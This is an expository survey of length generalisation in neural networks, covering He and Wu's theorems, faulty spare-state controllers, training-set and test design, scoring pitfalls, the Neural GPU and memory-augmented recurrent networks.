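*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2027) distinguishes two kinds of information that a learner's next action can depend on. A coordinate is a number that records where the learner is in the input, how many symbols it has counted or how many steps have passed, and on longer inputs it reaches values that never occur on shorter ones. A coincidence is whether two things match, which has the same two possible answers at every length.

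They illustrate the difference with two ways to reverse a string. One learner stores each symbol under its position number, then looks up the positions in descending order. After training on strings of up to 40 symbols, it has never used position number 41. The other learner raises a counter by one for each symbol it receives and lowers it by one for each symbol it writes. To choose each output symbol, it retrieves the one it stored when the counter last had its current value. The counter also reaches higher values on longer strings, but the learner only checks whether two values match.

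He and Wu prove a theorem about each kind of learner. If a learner reads a coordinate while it answers, then for every training length N there is a second learner, its twin, that acts identically in every situation the training inputs produce but gives a different answer on some longer input. The twin follows the same rule except when the coordinate takes a value that never occurs in training. He and Wu compare the twin to "quus", the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of an operation that agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5.

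The second theorem concerns a learner whose actions depend only on the current symbol, matches, stored records of finitely many kinds and a state from a fixed finite set. Each task has a length, which He and Wu call N_teach, such that any learner of this kind that is correct on all inputs up to that length is correct on every input its memory can hold. Such a learner can meet only finitely many situations, so it can follow only finitely many rules. Each wrong rule fails on some input, and N_teach is the length by which all of them have failed.

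They also define a smaller length, N*, for a single procedure. Strings of length up to N* are enough to produce every situation that can arise in the procedure. Their reversal procedure has eight situations, which depend on whether it is receiving or answering, which symbol it receives and which symbol is in memory. All eight occur on strings of up to two symbols, so N* is 2. For binary addition, which has to handle carries, N* is 9. Examples shorter than N* cannot determine the rule, because they leave some part of the procedure unused.

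The first theorem applies only if a network's answers depend on the signal it receives for each position. A transformer receives such a signal, but training may lead it to ignore the signal, so the theorem does not show that a network with access to positions must fail.

### Spare states

The faulty controllers seem at first to conflict with He and Wu's second theorem. These controllers receive no position or count from outside, and act only on the symbol under the head and a state from a small fixed set. Yet they match the correct controller on every short input and then fail on longer ones.

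This happens because a controller with more states than the task needs can use the extra states to count. He and Wu note that it can count through short inputs and change its answers on longer ones, so N_teach grows with the number of states. The faulty addition controller uses three extra states to delay its failure until the fourth digit. More states would delay it further, but any fixed number of states limits the delay.

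The smaller figure, N*, does not rule out these controllers. The correct increment table has an N* of 1, because the strings 0 and 1 together use all three of its lines. But the six-state machine reproduces the table's reads, writes and moves on every string of up to five digits, then fails at six. N* is therefore sufficient only for a learner whose states correspond to those of the procedure, and is a minimum for any other learner.

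If a machine for the increment has s working states, including any spare ones, and produces the correct trace on every string of up to s digits, it is correct at every length. While it carries, it moves left over a run of 1s, and each state it enters depends only on the one before. It must therefore return to an earlier state by the time it has read s ones, and after that it enters no new states. The strings of up to s digits have already tested each of those states on every symbol the machine can read in it. Traces on strings of up to six digits are therefore enough to exclude every faulty machine with six working states, but traces on strings of up to five digits are not.

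Most tasks allow no such calculation. The pair of machines that run T while reading their input can look identical until T halts. He and Wu's machines can also run a Turing machine at one step per input symbol, so the same construction applies to them. N_teach is finite for any given number of states, but no program can take the number of states and always return an upper limit on N_teach. He and Wu prove that a sufficient length exists, and Papazov and Flammarion's argument shows that there is no general way to find it.

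A real network has an enormous number of spare states. One of Papazov and colleagues' addition networks has a hidden state of 11 numbers at 32 bits each, which allows up to 2³⁵² states. A guarantee that depends on the number of states is useless at that size, unless training confines the network to a few of them. He and Wu add noise during training to confine it in this way, but when they trained on sums of up to ten symbols, just above the N* of 9, their system still learned a wrong rule that fitted those sums and failed on longer ones.

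### Choosing the examples

Training strings should extend at least to length N*, so that they use every line of the machine's table, and preferably well beyond it. Past N*, adding longer strings does more to exclude faulty rules than adding more short ones. For example, adding 111111 to the 62 strings of up to five digits rules out the six-state increment machine, which more examples of those shorter lengths could not do. For some tasks, no practical length is enough. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that the training length transformers need is uncomputable for tasks in C-RASP in general and exponential for those in a restricted part of it.

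Short strings are still worth including because they more often test what happens at the ends of the string. Half of all one-digit strings make the increment machine carry into the blank cell on the left, but a set of 1,000 random 20-digit strings has about one chance in a thousand of including one that does. The experimenter can avoid this gap by choosing the length of the final run of 1s first and then filling in the other digits at random.

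Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion built their 2025 training sets partly by hand. For binary addition they used only 20 traces: four from all the pairs of one-digit numbers, four from pairs of three-digit numbers that each repeat a single digit, and 12 from random pairs. The later version keeps the one-digit pairs and draws the rest at random. They warn that random sampling can miss a transition that the machine sometimes needs, and that even covering every transition may not exclude other controllers. The increment example confirms this second point, since the strings 0 and 1 cover its whole table but do not rule out the six-state machine. Papazov and colleagues have prepared sets that cover every reachable transition, but have not yet trained networks on them.

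The choice between pairs and traces affects both the amount of data and the meaning of a success.

| Training data | What the network must work out | Shortest string that excludes the six-state machine |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output pairs | the steps and the states | 111111 |
| Traces without states | the states | 111111 |
| Traces with states | how to apply the table | 1 |

Pairs let the network find its own method, so they suit experiments on whether it can discover one. Traces without states fix the method and provide many more corrections per example, but they are long. In the 2025 experiments, adding numbers of up to three digits took as many as 70 steps. For the six-state machine, these traces are no more informative than pairs, because whenever the machine's answer is correct, its visible steps are correct too.

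Traces that include states rule out the faulty machine as soon as it carries once, because it enters c1 while the correct machine stays in "carry". They also give the network the correct machine's table line by line. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion criticise *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* for this, arguing that its transformers only had to memorise a given algorithm.

Even if the states are hidden, the experimenter must choose which machine to trace, since many machines compute the same function. Papazov and Flammarion prove that for every computable function, some machine with extra tape symbols produces traces from which a fast algorithm can learn the function using a polynomial number of examples. Extra symbols can help because the machine can use them to record its progress on the tape, where the learner can see it, instead of in its hidden state.

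## Splitting by length and scoring the answers

After choosing the training examples, an experimenter has to decide how long the test strings will be, how to sample them, how many networks to train, when to stop training and what counts as a right answer. These decisions can determine whether the same experiment looks like a success or a failure. For example, the recurrent network with a tape that Delétang and colleagues trained on binary addition scored 100% in its best run and 74% on average.

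### Drawing the strings

Delétang and colleagues trained their models on strings of 1 to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. For each batch of 128 training strings, their program picks a length uniformly at random from the training range, then draws random strings of that length. Picking the length first keeps short strings in the data. If the program drew uniformly from all binary strings of up to 40 symbols, half the strings it drew would have exactly 40 symbols and fewer than one in a thousand would have 30 or fewer.

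Training lasts a million batches, so each length gets about 3.2 million strings. The input for reversal can be any binary string, so training covers practically every string of up to 17 digits but only about three in a million 40-digit strings. A control on new strings from the training range should therefore use lengths near the top of that range.

Whether a model generalises to longer strings can depend on the range of lengths it was trained on. A recurrent network with a stack learned to reverse strings of up to 500 symbols after training on strings of up to 40, but it failed on longer strings when Delétang and colleagues reduced the maximum training length to below 10. They suspect that it memorised the short strings. A failure is therefore stronger evidence against a model if it persists with a wider training range.

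A single average over all test lengths hides where a network starts to fail, while separate scores for each length show it. Of the lengths from 41 to 500, 87% are above 100, so a network that is perfect on strings of up to 100 binary digits and guesses on longer ones would average 57%. That is hard to tell from the 50% it would get by guessing at every length.

The test lengths should not all be multiples of the same number. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked seven language models to add pairs of random numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits. GPT-5 did significantly better when the length was a multiple of three, probably because it receives digits in groups of three. Testing only at 30, 60 and 90 digits would have overstated its accuracy.

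The number of strings at each length limits what a perfect score can show. If a network fails on a fraction q of strings, it passes n random ones with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when q is about 3/n. A perfect score on 1,000 strings is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%, while a perfect score on ten is good evidence only that it is below 26%.

### Seeds and stopping rules

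A number called the seed determines the random weights from which a network starts training. Delétang and colleagues trained each type of network from ten seeds at each of three learning rates and reported the best run. They wanted to know whether a type of network can learn a task at all, and one success shows that it can. The average over seeds shows how reliably training finds the solution.

| Network | Task | Best run | Average run |
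|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent with tape | binary addition | 100.0% | 74.3% |
| Recurrent with tape | missing duplicate | 100.0% | 66.1% |
| Recurrent with stack | reversal | 100.0% | 96.2% |
| LSTM | bucket sort | 99.3% | 79.4% |
| Transformer | bucket sort | 91.9% | 35.7% |

The best run also tends to improve with the number of attempts. Because some networks had extra settings to try, the tape network got 180 runs per task, the transformer 150 and the simple recurrent network 30. If one run in a hundred succeeds, 30 runs have a 26% chance of including a success and 180 runs have 84%. The extra attempts probably matter little here, since all of the simple recurrent network's runs on binary addition stayed close to 50%.

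An average without a measure of spread can be misleading too. Goo, Yun and Jung (2026), in *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*, trained two versions of a recurrent network to keep a running total modulo 5 on sequences of up to 40 digits. At 80 digits, the two versions averaged 69.2% and 70.8% over seven seeds, with standard deviations of 22.4 and 8.3 percentage points. A single training run of the first version could therefore give a very good result or a very poor one.

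Runs that fit the training data equally well can perform very differently on longer strings. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, ten runs on addition all reached near-zero training error but differed greatly on longer sums. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) found large differences between five runs that used the same data and differed only in their starting weights. Accuracy on lengths within the training range soon settled, while accuracy on longer sums kept rising and falling during training. An experimenter who stops training when accuracy on the long test strings peaks, or keeps the seed that does best on them, has used the test to choose the network.

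Goo and colleagues prevent this by training every network for exactly 40,000 updates and taking the main result from the final weights. As a check, they also test the version of each network that had the lowest error on a separate set of 40-digit sequences. Scores on longer sequences never affect which version they choose. Researchers can also legitimately choose a version using a validation set of somewhat longer strings. Butoi and colleagues did this with strings of up to 80 symbols, so their test shows unaided generalisation only beyond 80.

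### Right symbols and right answers

Delétang and colleagues measured token accuracy, the share of output symbols that are correct, and counted a score of 90% or more as success. Exact match is a stricter measure, under which an answer is correct only if every symbol is. If each symbol is correct with probability p, independently of the others, an answer of n symbols is an exact match with probability pⁿ.

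| Each symbol right | 10 symbols all right | 100 symbols all right | 1,000 symbols all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A network could therefore pass the 90% threshold on 100-symbol answers while getting almost none of them fully right. This affects only a few of Delétang and colleagues' results, because most of their successful networks scored 100.0% and seven of the 15 tasks have one-symbol answers, for which the two measures are the same.

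Token accuracy is least informative when the output closely resembles the input. For example, incrementing a random binary number changes only two digits on average, so a network that copied its 100-digit input would get about 98% of the digits right but never produce a correct answer.

In practice, errors in different symbols are rarely independent. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) found that wrong answers to 20-digit sums usually had only a few wrong digits, mostly the first or second. Bie and colleagues found two common kinds of error. In one, the model adds the numbers with one of them shifted sideways, which can make most of the digits wrong. In the other, it misjudges whether to carry in a column that adds up to 9 or 10. The carry errors are largely consistent with each such column going wrong independently with probability p, so a sum with n of these columns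 comes out right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The number of digits then matters only because longer sums have more of these columns.

Exact match can't distinguish an answer with one wrong digit from a random string, because both score zero. Token accuracy helps, provided the experimenter also reports the score for guessing. With language models, the result also depends on how the grader finds the answer in the response. Bie and colleagues accept a response if any run of digits in it equals the correct sum, even if the model's final answer is a different number.

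### Right steps and right runs

In teacher-forced scoring, the experimenter gives the network the correct earlier steps of a trace and scores the next step it produces. In free-running scoring, the network continues from its own earlier steps, as it would have to in use. If errors are independent, a network that gets 99.9% of steps right under teacher forcing completes only about 37% of 1,000-step traces without a mistake. The longest additions tested by Papazov and colleagues take 50,070,010 steps. To have an even chance of completing one, a network must average less than one error in 72 million steps.

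If an answer counts as correct only when the entire trace is right, both methods give the same result for a network that chooses its steps deterministically, because the network receives the same input either way until its first mistake. Papazov and colleagues therefore feed in the correct trace and require every write and move to match. They note that rounding can break the equivalence if the test does its arithmetic in a different order from a real run.

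The average share of correct steps can differ greatly between teacher-forced scoring and a free run. Suppose a network writes the parity of a string after each symbol, working it out from the new symbol and the last answer it sees, and makes one mistake halfway through. Under teacher forcing, the network is given the correct answer before the next step, so only one answer is wrong. In a free run, the mistake reverses every later answer, so half of all its answers are wrong.

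This issue does not arise in Delétang and colleagues' main experiments because the networks never see their output. In a second version, the networks received the correct output so far during training and their own output so far during testing. The recurrent networks, with and without added memory, scored much the same as in the main experiments.

### What random strings leave out

A random binary string ends in at least k ones with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Suppose an increment model works unless the carry has to pass more than ten digits. It fails only on strings that end in 11 or more ones, about one in 2,048, so it scores 99.95% on random strings but zero on long strings of ones. A test of 1,000 random strings has a 61% chance of including none of its failures. Using longer random strings does not make failures more likely, because the carry starts at the last digit and extra digits on the left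 don't affect how far it goes.

When two binary numbers are added, a carry can start in any column, so longer numbers give more chances for a long carry. A column of two random digits starts a carry a quarter of the time, when both are 1, and passes on an incoming carry half the time, when exactly one is 1. A sum of two random n-digit numbers therefore contains about (n/4) × 2⁻ᵏ carries that pass through at least k further columns. For 2,000-digit numbers and k = 20, that is about one such carry in 2,100 sums. A well-known network appeared to have learned addition when tested on random numbers of this size.

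### The Neural GPU

In *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) designed a network to learn multiplication, which takes more steps than most networks perform. They named it the Neural GPU after graphics processors, which carry out many operations at once. For an input of n symbols, the network uses a grid n cells long and four wide, with 24 numbers in each cell. The input symbols go into the first row, one per cell, and all other cells start at zero.

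The network then updates all the cells at the same time, using the same weights everywhere. Each update turns the grid s into

u ⊙ s + (1 − u) ⊙ tanh(U ∗ (r ⊙ s) + B).

Here ∗ combines each cell with its immediate neighbours using the weights U, ⊙ multiplies corresponding entries, and B is a set of learned constants. The network also computes the gates u and r from neighbouring cells, and their values lie between 0 and 1. Where u is close to 1, a cell keeps its old content. Each step applies two such updates with different weights. After n steps, the network reads one output symbol from each cell in the first row.

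The grid and the number of steps both grow with the input length n, so the total work grows with n², which is enough in principle for schoolbook multiplication. The design is closer to a cellular automaton than to a Turing machine because it has no head, every cell follows the same local rule, and information moves only one cell per update.

Kaiser and Sutskever trained it on pairs of binary numbers of up to 20 bits, written one after the other with the lowest digit first. They used 10,000 random examples for each length and moved on to longer numbers once the network got most of the current ones fully right. For each task they trained 729 networks with different settings and seeds, and reported the best. These are its exact-match scores on addition, compared with those of two other networks:

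| Bits per number | Neural GPU | Recurrent with stack | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| 100 | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| 200 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The best Neural GPU multiplied 2,000-bit numbers without error, while the LSTM could not multiply even 20-bit numbers. Many of the 729 networks worked at 200 bits, but usually only a few still worked at 2,000.

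A year later, in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) tested such networks on numbers chosen to be difficult. Networks that correctly added more than 99% of long random numbers typically failed when a carry had to pass more than 20 digits. Tests on random numbers would almost never reveal this failure, even at 2,000 bits. The limit is about the length of the longest carry possible in 20-bit training numbers, as one would expect if the networks had learned a rule like the faulty increment machine's.

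Adding training examples with long carries did not solve the problem. These examples still had only 20 digits, and the networks learned to handle carries of 20 digits but not 30.

Price and colleagues then trained a decimal addition network from 1,121 seeds and measured how long a carry had to be before half the answers were wrong. For 94% of the networks, the limit was between 7 and 9 digits. Another 5.5% reached at least 33, and the best reached 112. A random decimal column passes on a carry only one time in ten, so random tests would hardly distinguish these groups. They roughly extrapolate that finding a network that could carry through 1,000 digits would take 200 million runs.

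Networks trained to multiply failed on inputs that look much easier than random ones. One that made errors on fewer than 1% of random pairs of 100-digit numbers could multiply 2 by 2, but not when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. One network failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits written this way. Networks trained from different random seeds failed on different pairs, so averaging the outputs of several networks could remove these errors. But all the networks failed when a carry had to move across many digits.

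Later versions of the Neural GPU did better, but their scores depended heavily on whether bits or whole answers were counted. Freivalds and Liepins (2017), in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, trained five networks to multiply 20-bit numbers. On 2,000-bit numbers, all five got more than 90% of the output bits right. Many of the long answers still contained an error, and even the best network got 19 of 1,024 wrong. Most of the networks also made a few mistakes on short numbers, sometimes on examples from the training set.

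Robinson (2020), in *Progress Extrapolating Algorithmic Learning to Arbitrary Sequence Lengths*, suspected that small numerical errors build up over many steps. Rounding the network's internal numbers to a few fixed values after each step raised its accuracy at length 900 from 97% to 100% on random sums, and from 98.5% to 100% on sums with long carries. But the digits of the two numbers came in matching pairs, which makes addition easier.

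### Structured test inputs

The Neural GPU results led Papazov and colleagues to use two scores. For the first, a network must get every step right on ten random pairs of numbers of a given length. For the second, it must also pass every pair in which each number repeats a single digit (four pairs in binary, 100 in decimal). They trained their main type of controller on binary addition of numbers with up to three digits, using nine training schedules. All nine networks passed the random test at 5,000 digits, but only five also passed the repeated-digit test.

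Adding numbers made of repeated digits doesn't always test whether a network can pass a carry across many columns. In the binary sum 1111 + 1111, every column produces a carry, so a network that looks only one column back can get the answer right, but in 1111 + 0001 a single carry has to travel the whole length. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) uses separate test sets for the largest possible carries, for closely related numbers, and for sums close to gaining a digit. Transformers that scored above 97% on random sums of two to four numbers generally stayed accurate on these sets. Their accuracy fell when they had more numbers to add, especially on the sets with large carries and with sums near a change in length.

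The most useful structured inputs depend on the task and on how a network is likely to go wrong. Some possibilities, with the highest digit first, are:

| Task | Inputs to add | Fault they can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Increment | 11…1, and final runs of 1s of every length | a limit on carrying |
| Addition | 11…1 + 00…01, and repeated digits | a limit on carrying, or errors on uniform input |
| Multiplication | small numbers with many zeros in front | a method that works only on typical digits |
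| Parity | all 0s, all 1s, and a single 1 | a count that works only when about half the digits are 1 |
| Reversal and duplication | a single 1 among 0s, in every position | output in the wrong place |

These inputs need a separate score, because if ten of them are mixed with 10,000 random strings, failing all ten lowers the average by only 0.1 percentage points. A model that passes all ten could still fail on untested strings, and only exhaustive checking or a proof can rule that out.

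### What to state when reporting a test

- The exact format of the input and output, including digit order, padding and the treatment of overflow.
- The training range, how the experimenter drew lengths and strings, and the number of training examples.
- The test lengths, the number of strings at each length, and a separate score for each length.
- The number of seeds and settings tried for each type of network, with the best score, the average and the spread.
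- The stopping rule, and the data used to choose between runs or between versions of a network.
- Exact match and token accuracy, with the scores for guessing and for copying the input.
- Whether scoring was teacher-forced or free-running, and the number of steps in the longest run.
- The structured inputs and their scores, including the longest carry that the network handled.
- Whether the network failed at the longest length or the test simply ended there, and whether the test covered the lengths in between. Papazov and colleagues' search starts with the longest length and stops if the network passes, so it can leave shorter lengths untested.

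## Recurrent networks and networks with added memory

Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, gave a neural network a separate memory that it could read and write, like a Turing machine's tape. In one test, the network received a series of binary vectors followed by an end marker, then had to reproduce the series. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) reports that this network did much better than an LSTM with no added memory, which did not generalise well to longer inputs. Aleš (2016), in *Neural Turing Machines: Convergence of Copy Tasks*, later trained a network of the same design that accurately copied sequences six times as long as those it was trained on.

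The main obstacle was training, which calculates how the error would change if each of the network's parameters changed slightly. Every operation therefore has to vary smoothly with the parameters, but an ordinary tape head can only move in whole cells. Graves and colleagues solved this by spreading the head over the whole memory. Each location i gets a weight w(i), the weights add up to 1, and reading returns the weighted average Σ w(i)M(i), where M(i) is the content of location i. Writing changes each location in proportion to its weight.

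This smoothness makes the memory less exact. Suppose the head should stay still, but the network gives a weight of 0.8 to staying and 0.1 to moving one place in each direction. After one step, 80% of the head's weight is in the right place, and after two steps, 66%. To counteract this, the network can raise the weights to a power and rescale them. Squaring and rescaling 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 raises the middle weight to 0.97.

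### Plain recurrent networks and LSTMs

A plain recurrent network computes its new hidden state as

hₜ = σ(Uxₜ + Rhₜ₋₁),

where xₜ represents the current symbol, U and R are learned weights, and σ squeezes each number into a fixed range such as 0 to 1. The network calculates its output from hₜ. Nothing else carries over to the next step, so hₜ has to hold everything the network will need later.

Delétang and colleagues examined the hidden states of a network that had learned parity and found four clusters, one for each combination of the parity so far and the last symbol. A finite-state machine needs only two states for this task. The researchers suggest that the network also tracks the parity of the 0s.

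The formula gives another reason for the extra clusters. Suppose the network had only two hidden states, "even" and "odd". The state and the symbol contribute separately to the sum inside σ, so for any unit, the sums for even-then-0 and odd-then-1 add up to the same total as the sums for even-then-1 and odd-then-0. The first pair must both produce the unit's "even" value, and the second pair its "odd" value. Because σ never falls as its input rises, this is possible only if the two values are equal, which would make the two states identical. A plain one-layer network therefore needs more than two hidden states for parity.

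An LSTM adds a cell, whose value is

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜc̃ₜ.

The gate fₜ controls how much of the old value the cell keeps, and iₜ controls how much of the new value c̃ₜ it adds. Both gates lie between 0 and 1. If they stay near 1, and c̃ₜ is near 1 when the input is 1 and near 0 when it is 0, the cell counts the 1s, so after 1011 it holds about 3. A plain network has no such running total, because σ squeezes its numbers back into the same range at every step.

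Joulin and Mikolov (2015), in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, tested counting with blocks such as aaabbb, where the network must predict when the b's will end. They trained on blocks with fewer than 20 a's and tested on up to 60. The LSTM was right at every length. The plain recurrent network was right at only a quarter of the lengths, all of them within the training range. But reversing or copying a string requires the order of its symbols, which a count does not record.

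### Soft stacks and soft tapes

Joulin and Mikolov added a stack to a plain recurrent network, which acts as the controller. At each step, the controller assigns weights to pushing, popping and doing nothing, and the three weights add up to 1. An ordinary stack would carry out only one of these actions. The soft stack works out the result of each and averages them, so its new top value is

a(push) × new value + a(pop) × value below the top + a(nothing) × old top value.

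The same rule applies further down the stack, where a push moves each value down one place and a pop moves each value up one. If the top two values are 1 and 0 and the controller pushes another 1 with weight 0.9 and pops with weight 0.1, the new top is 0.9 instead of 1. Training can adjust the weights to bring the result closer to 1.

*Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) describes what the controller reads from such a stack as a weighted average over all possible action sequences. Each sequence's weight is the product of its actions' weights. Reversing 500 symbols takes 1,000 actions, so even if each intended action has a weight of 0.999, the intended sequence has only 37% of the weight before rescaling. The stack therefore works reliably on long strings only if the actions become almost discrete.

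Rounding a network's actions to discrete values at test time can improve its accuracy. Joulin and Mikolov tested their network on strings made of a block of a's, a block of b's and a block of c's, with as many c's as a's and b's combined. The network was right at 43% of lengths without rounding and 100% with it.

Delétang and colleagues based their tape network on a design in *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages* (2019). The tape network's controller averages over five actions. Three write in the current cell and then move left, move right or stay. The other two jump left or right by the length of the input, without writing. Each cell holds eight numbers. In some runs, the network also gets extra steps between input and output to rearrange the tape.

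When one of these networks duplicated the string aaba, it wrote the input to the tape, moving left after each symbol. It then mixed two actions, jumping right and staying in place. Averaging the two results presumably left two fainter copies of the string on the tape, four cells apart. The network then jumped again, back to the start, waited until the output began, and read the symbols one by one.

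An ordinary Turing machine has to cross the string cell by cell to find where the second copy should go, but the tape network's designers gave it a jump of that length. Its success at duplication therefore shows that it learned to use the jump, but doesn't show that it learned to measure the string.

### Results on the fifteen tasks

Delétang and colleagues trained 20,910 models, including transformers. The table shows the best result from ten seeds for some of the 15 tasks, measured as the average percentage of correct symbols on strings of 41 to 500 symbols.

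| Task | Plain | LSTM | With stack | With tape | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 50 |
| Reversal | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 50 |
| Modular arithmetic with brackets | 41.3 | 59.2 | 96.1 | 95.4 | 20 |
| Duplication | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100.0 | 50 |
| Binary addition | 50.3 | 55.5 | 52.7 | 100.0 | 50 |
| Binary multiplication | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 50 |
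| Bucket sort | 27.9 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 20 |

The plain network scored 100% on all four regular tasks and failed on the rest. Adding a stack let it do reversal and bracketed arithmetic, and adding a tape let it do duplication and addition. It still failed at multiplication, as expected, because it cannot take enough steps.

The networks also appeared to use their memory as the tasks require. For reversal, the stack network pushed every symbol until the input ended, then popped until the output was complete. For bracketed arithmetic, it pushed the result so far at each opening bracket and popped it at the closing one. On parity, it pushed nothing and relied on its recurrent controller alone. These patterns of memory use are better evidence of a general procedure than the scores alone. However, Delétang and colleagues note that they did not extract the full machine from any network, so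 they cannot claim success at every length.

More flexible memory can be harder to train. On stack manipulation, where the input lists pushes and pops to carry out, the stack and tape networks both scored 100% in their best runs, but across seeds the stack network averaged 94% and the tape network 67%. Replacing the plain controller with an LSTM had mixed effects. The stack network's best score rose from 78% to 99% on bucket sort but fell from 96% to 61% on bracketed arithmetic. Delétang and colleagues suggest that an LSTM controller does not always settle into a finite set of states, so it uses the stack less reliably.

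The missing duplicate task, in which a model must fill in a hidden symbol in a binary word written twice, is easier than its level in the Chomsky hierarchy suggests. He and Wu note that the full string must contain an even number of 1s, so a two-state machine can find the hidden symbol by tracking the parity of the visible ones. This may explain why one of Delétang and colleagues' networks solved the task with a stack of only one cell, which surprised them. Their plain recurrent network and LSTM both scored 100% on parity but stayed close to chance on missing duplicate. He and Wu later trained three LSTMs that all solved missing duplicate, so the earlier LSTM failed because of its training, not a limit of the architecture.

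### Pairs of recurrent networks

Wang's pairs of recurrent networks, in which one reads and the other writes, have no stack or tape. The training strings had 6 to 15 letters, with 1,000 strings of each length. In some pairs, attention let the writing network draw on every hidden state of the reading network. The best LSTM pairs with attention got these percentages of answers entirely right:

| Task | Example | New strings of 6–15 letters | Strings of 1–5 or 16–30 letters |
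|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | abc → abc | 100.0 | 36.4 |
| Reversal | abc → cba | 99.9 | 25.8 |
| Two copies | abc → abcabc | 99.6 | 20.3 |
| As many copies as letters | abc → abcabcabc | 73.9 | 6.1 |

Attention gave the pairs access to the whole input but did not make them general. In preliminary experiments, pairs with attention trained on lengths 11 to 30 and 41 to 60 also worked on lengths 31 to 40, but not on lengths above 60.

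The small training sets explain some of the failures but probably not all. Without attention, the plain pair correctly produced two copies for only 6% of new strings of lengths seen in training. With three times as much data and longer training, this rose to 85%, but the pair still failed on every string of other lengths.

On the last task, the plain pair with attention got 98% of symbols right on familiar lengths but only 2% of whole answers. Wang tested such pairs on a different target, which was 40 copies of each input. A larger version learned to repeat the string but not when to stop, and on average it got 96% of the way through an answer before its first mistake.

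### Counters that the controller cannot read

He and Wu built a memory around cyclic counters, which they call clocks. Each clock has five rings with 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 positions. All five advance together, so the same combination returns only after 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2,310 moves. The controller is a gated recurrent network similar to an LSTM. It can move each of three clocks by up to two places in either direction or reset it to zero, but it never receives a clock's reading.

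At every step, the system stores a record of 16 numbers, labelled with the current readings. A lookup then finds the latest suitable record whose label matches what a clock shows now, or a reading one or two places away. The controller receives the record and a signal that says whether there was a match. The following run reverses 110 with one clock that starts at zero:

| Step | Input | Clock moves to | Reading looked up | Output |
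|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | none | none |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | none | none |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | none | none |
| 4 | end of input | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | none | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | none | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The lookup accepts only records made while the input was arriving. Otherwise, the lookup at step 5 would return the record from step 4, when the clock also showed 2.

Training begins with soft clocks and soft matches, for the same reason that the stack and tape networks use averages. The clocks and matches gradually become sharper, and the last part of training uses exact moves. At test time, moves and matches are both exact. He and Wu also trained versions whose clocks stayed soft. These still fitted the training lengths, but their accuracy at length 500 was only 48% to 71% on four tasks that require memory.

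The main experiment used Delétang and colleagues' 15 tasks and strings of up to 40 symbols, with three seeds per task and up to six attempts for each. A run counted as fitting if it got at least 99% of symbols right on new strings of 31 to 40 symbols. Of the 45 runs, 30 fitted, and 27 of those also extrapolated, averaging at least 99% on lengths 41 to 500. For LSTMs under the same test, 19 runs fitted and 12 of those extrapolated.

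The system averaged at least 99% accuracy over its three seeds on nine tasks, including reversal, duplication and binary addition. It averaged only 27% on bracketed arithmetic, although one clock is enough for that task and the earlier stack network had reached 96% in its best run. In two of the three runs on bracketed arithmetic, disabling the lookups reduced accuracy at training lengths only from 90% to 83% or 84%, so the controllers were apparently handling most short inputs without the memory. On reversal, disabling the lookups reduced accuracy to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

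In another experiment, three systems learned reversal from strings of at most five symbols. He and Wu then replaced the clocks with larger ones, whose rings had 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23 positions and repeated a combination only after 1,062,347 moves. Without further training, all three systems reversed a random string of a million symbols without error. Three other systems, trained on strings of at most three symbols, scored between 51% and 98% on lengths 41 to 500.

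### What training had to find

He and Wu designed the clocks, the exact matching and the rule that the latest match takes precedence. The model only had to learn how to move the clocks, what to record, which records to accept and what to output. Reversal involves only eight situations. The available moves and lookups are those He and Wu used in their hand-written solutions to 13 of the 15 tasks.

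The million-symbol result is therefore mainly evidence about the memory. He and Wu prove that larger clocks cannot change what a controller does on inputs that smaller clocks could already handle, and that they let the same rule run for longer. Their theory also predicts how reversal fails when a clock is too small. If the clock's readings repeat after L moves, a string of n > L symbols should score (L + (n − L)/2)/n, because lookups beyond the first L return unrelated bits that are right half the time. With L = 60 and n = 120, that is 75%. The measured scores differed from the formula by 0.27 percentage points on average.

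The controllers still had to learn how to move the clocks, since training gave them only inputs and correct outputs. Controllers trained from different seeds arranged the same procedure differently. In every system trained on reversal, at least one clock moved forward during the input and back during the answer, while in every system trained on duplication, a clock returned to zero and ran forward again. The clocks were given in advance, but so is a Turing machine's tape, and that does not make the machine's rule table less general.

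He and Wu also gave some controllers the number of the current step, to test how much depends on hiding the position. On reversal and duplication, the systems remained exact at length 500, and shifting the step number changed none of the answers on strings of 31 to 40 symbols. On modular arithmetic without brackets, the controllers did use the step number, and accuracy at length 500 fell to between 29% and 67%. Controllers do not always learn to ignore information that fails to generalise, so withholding it is an important part of the design.

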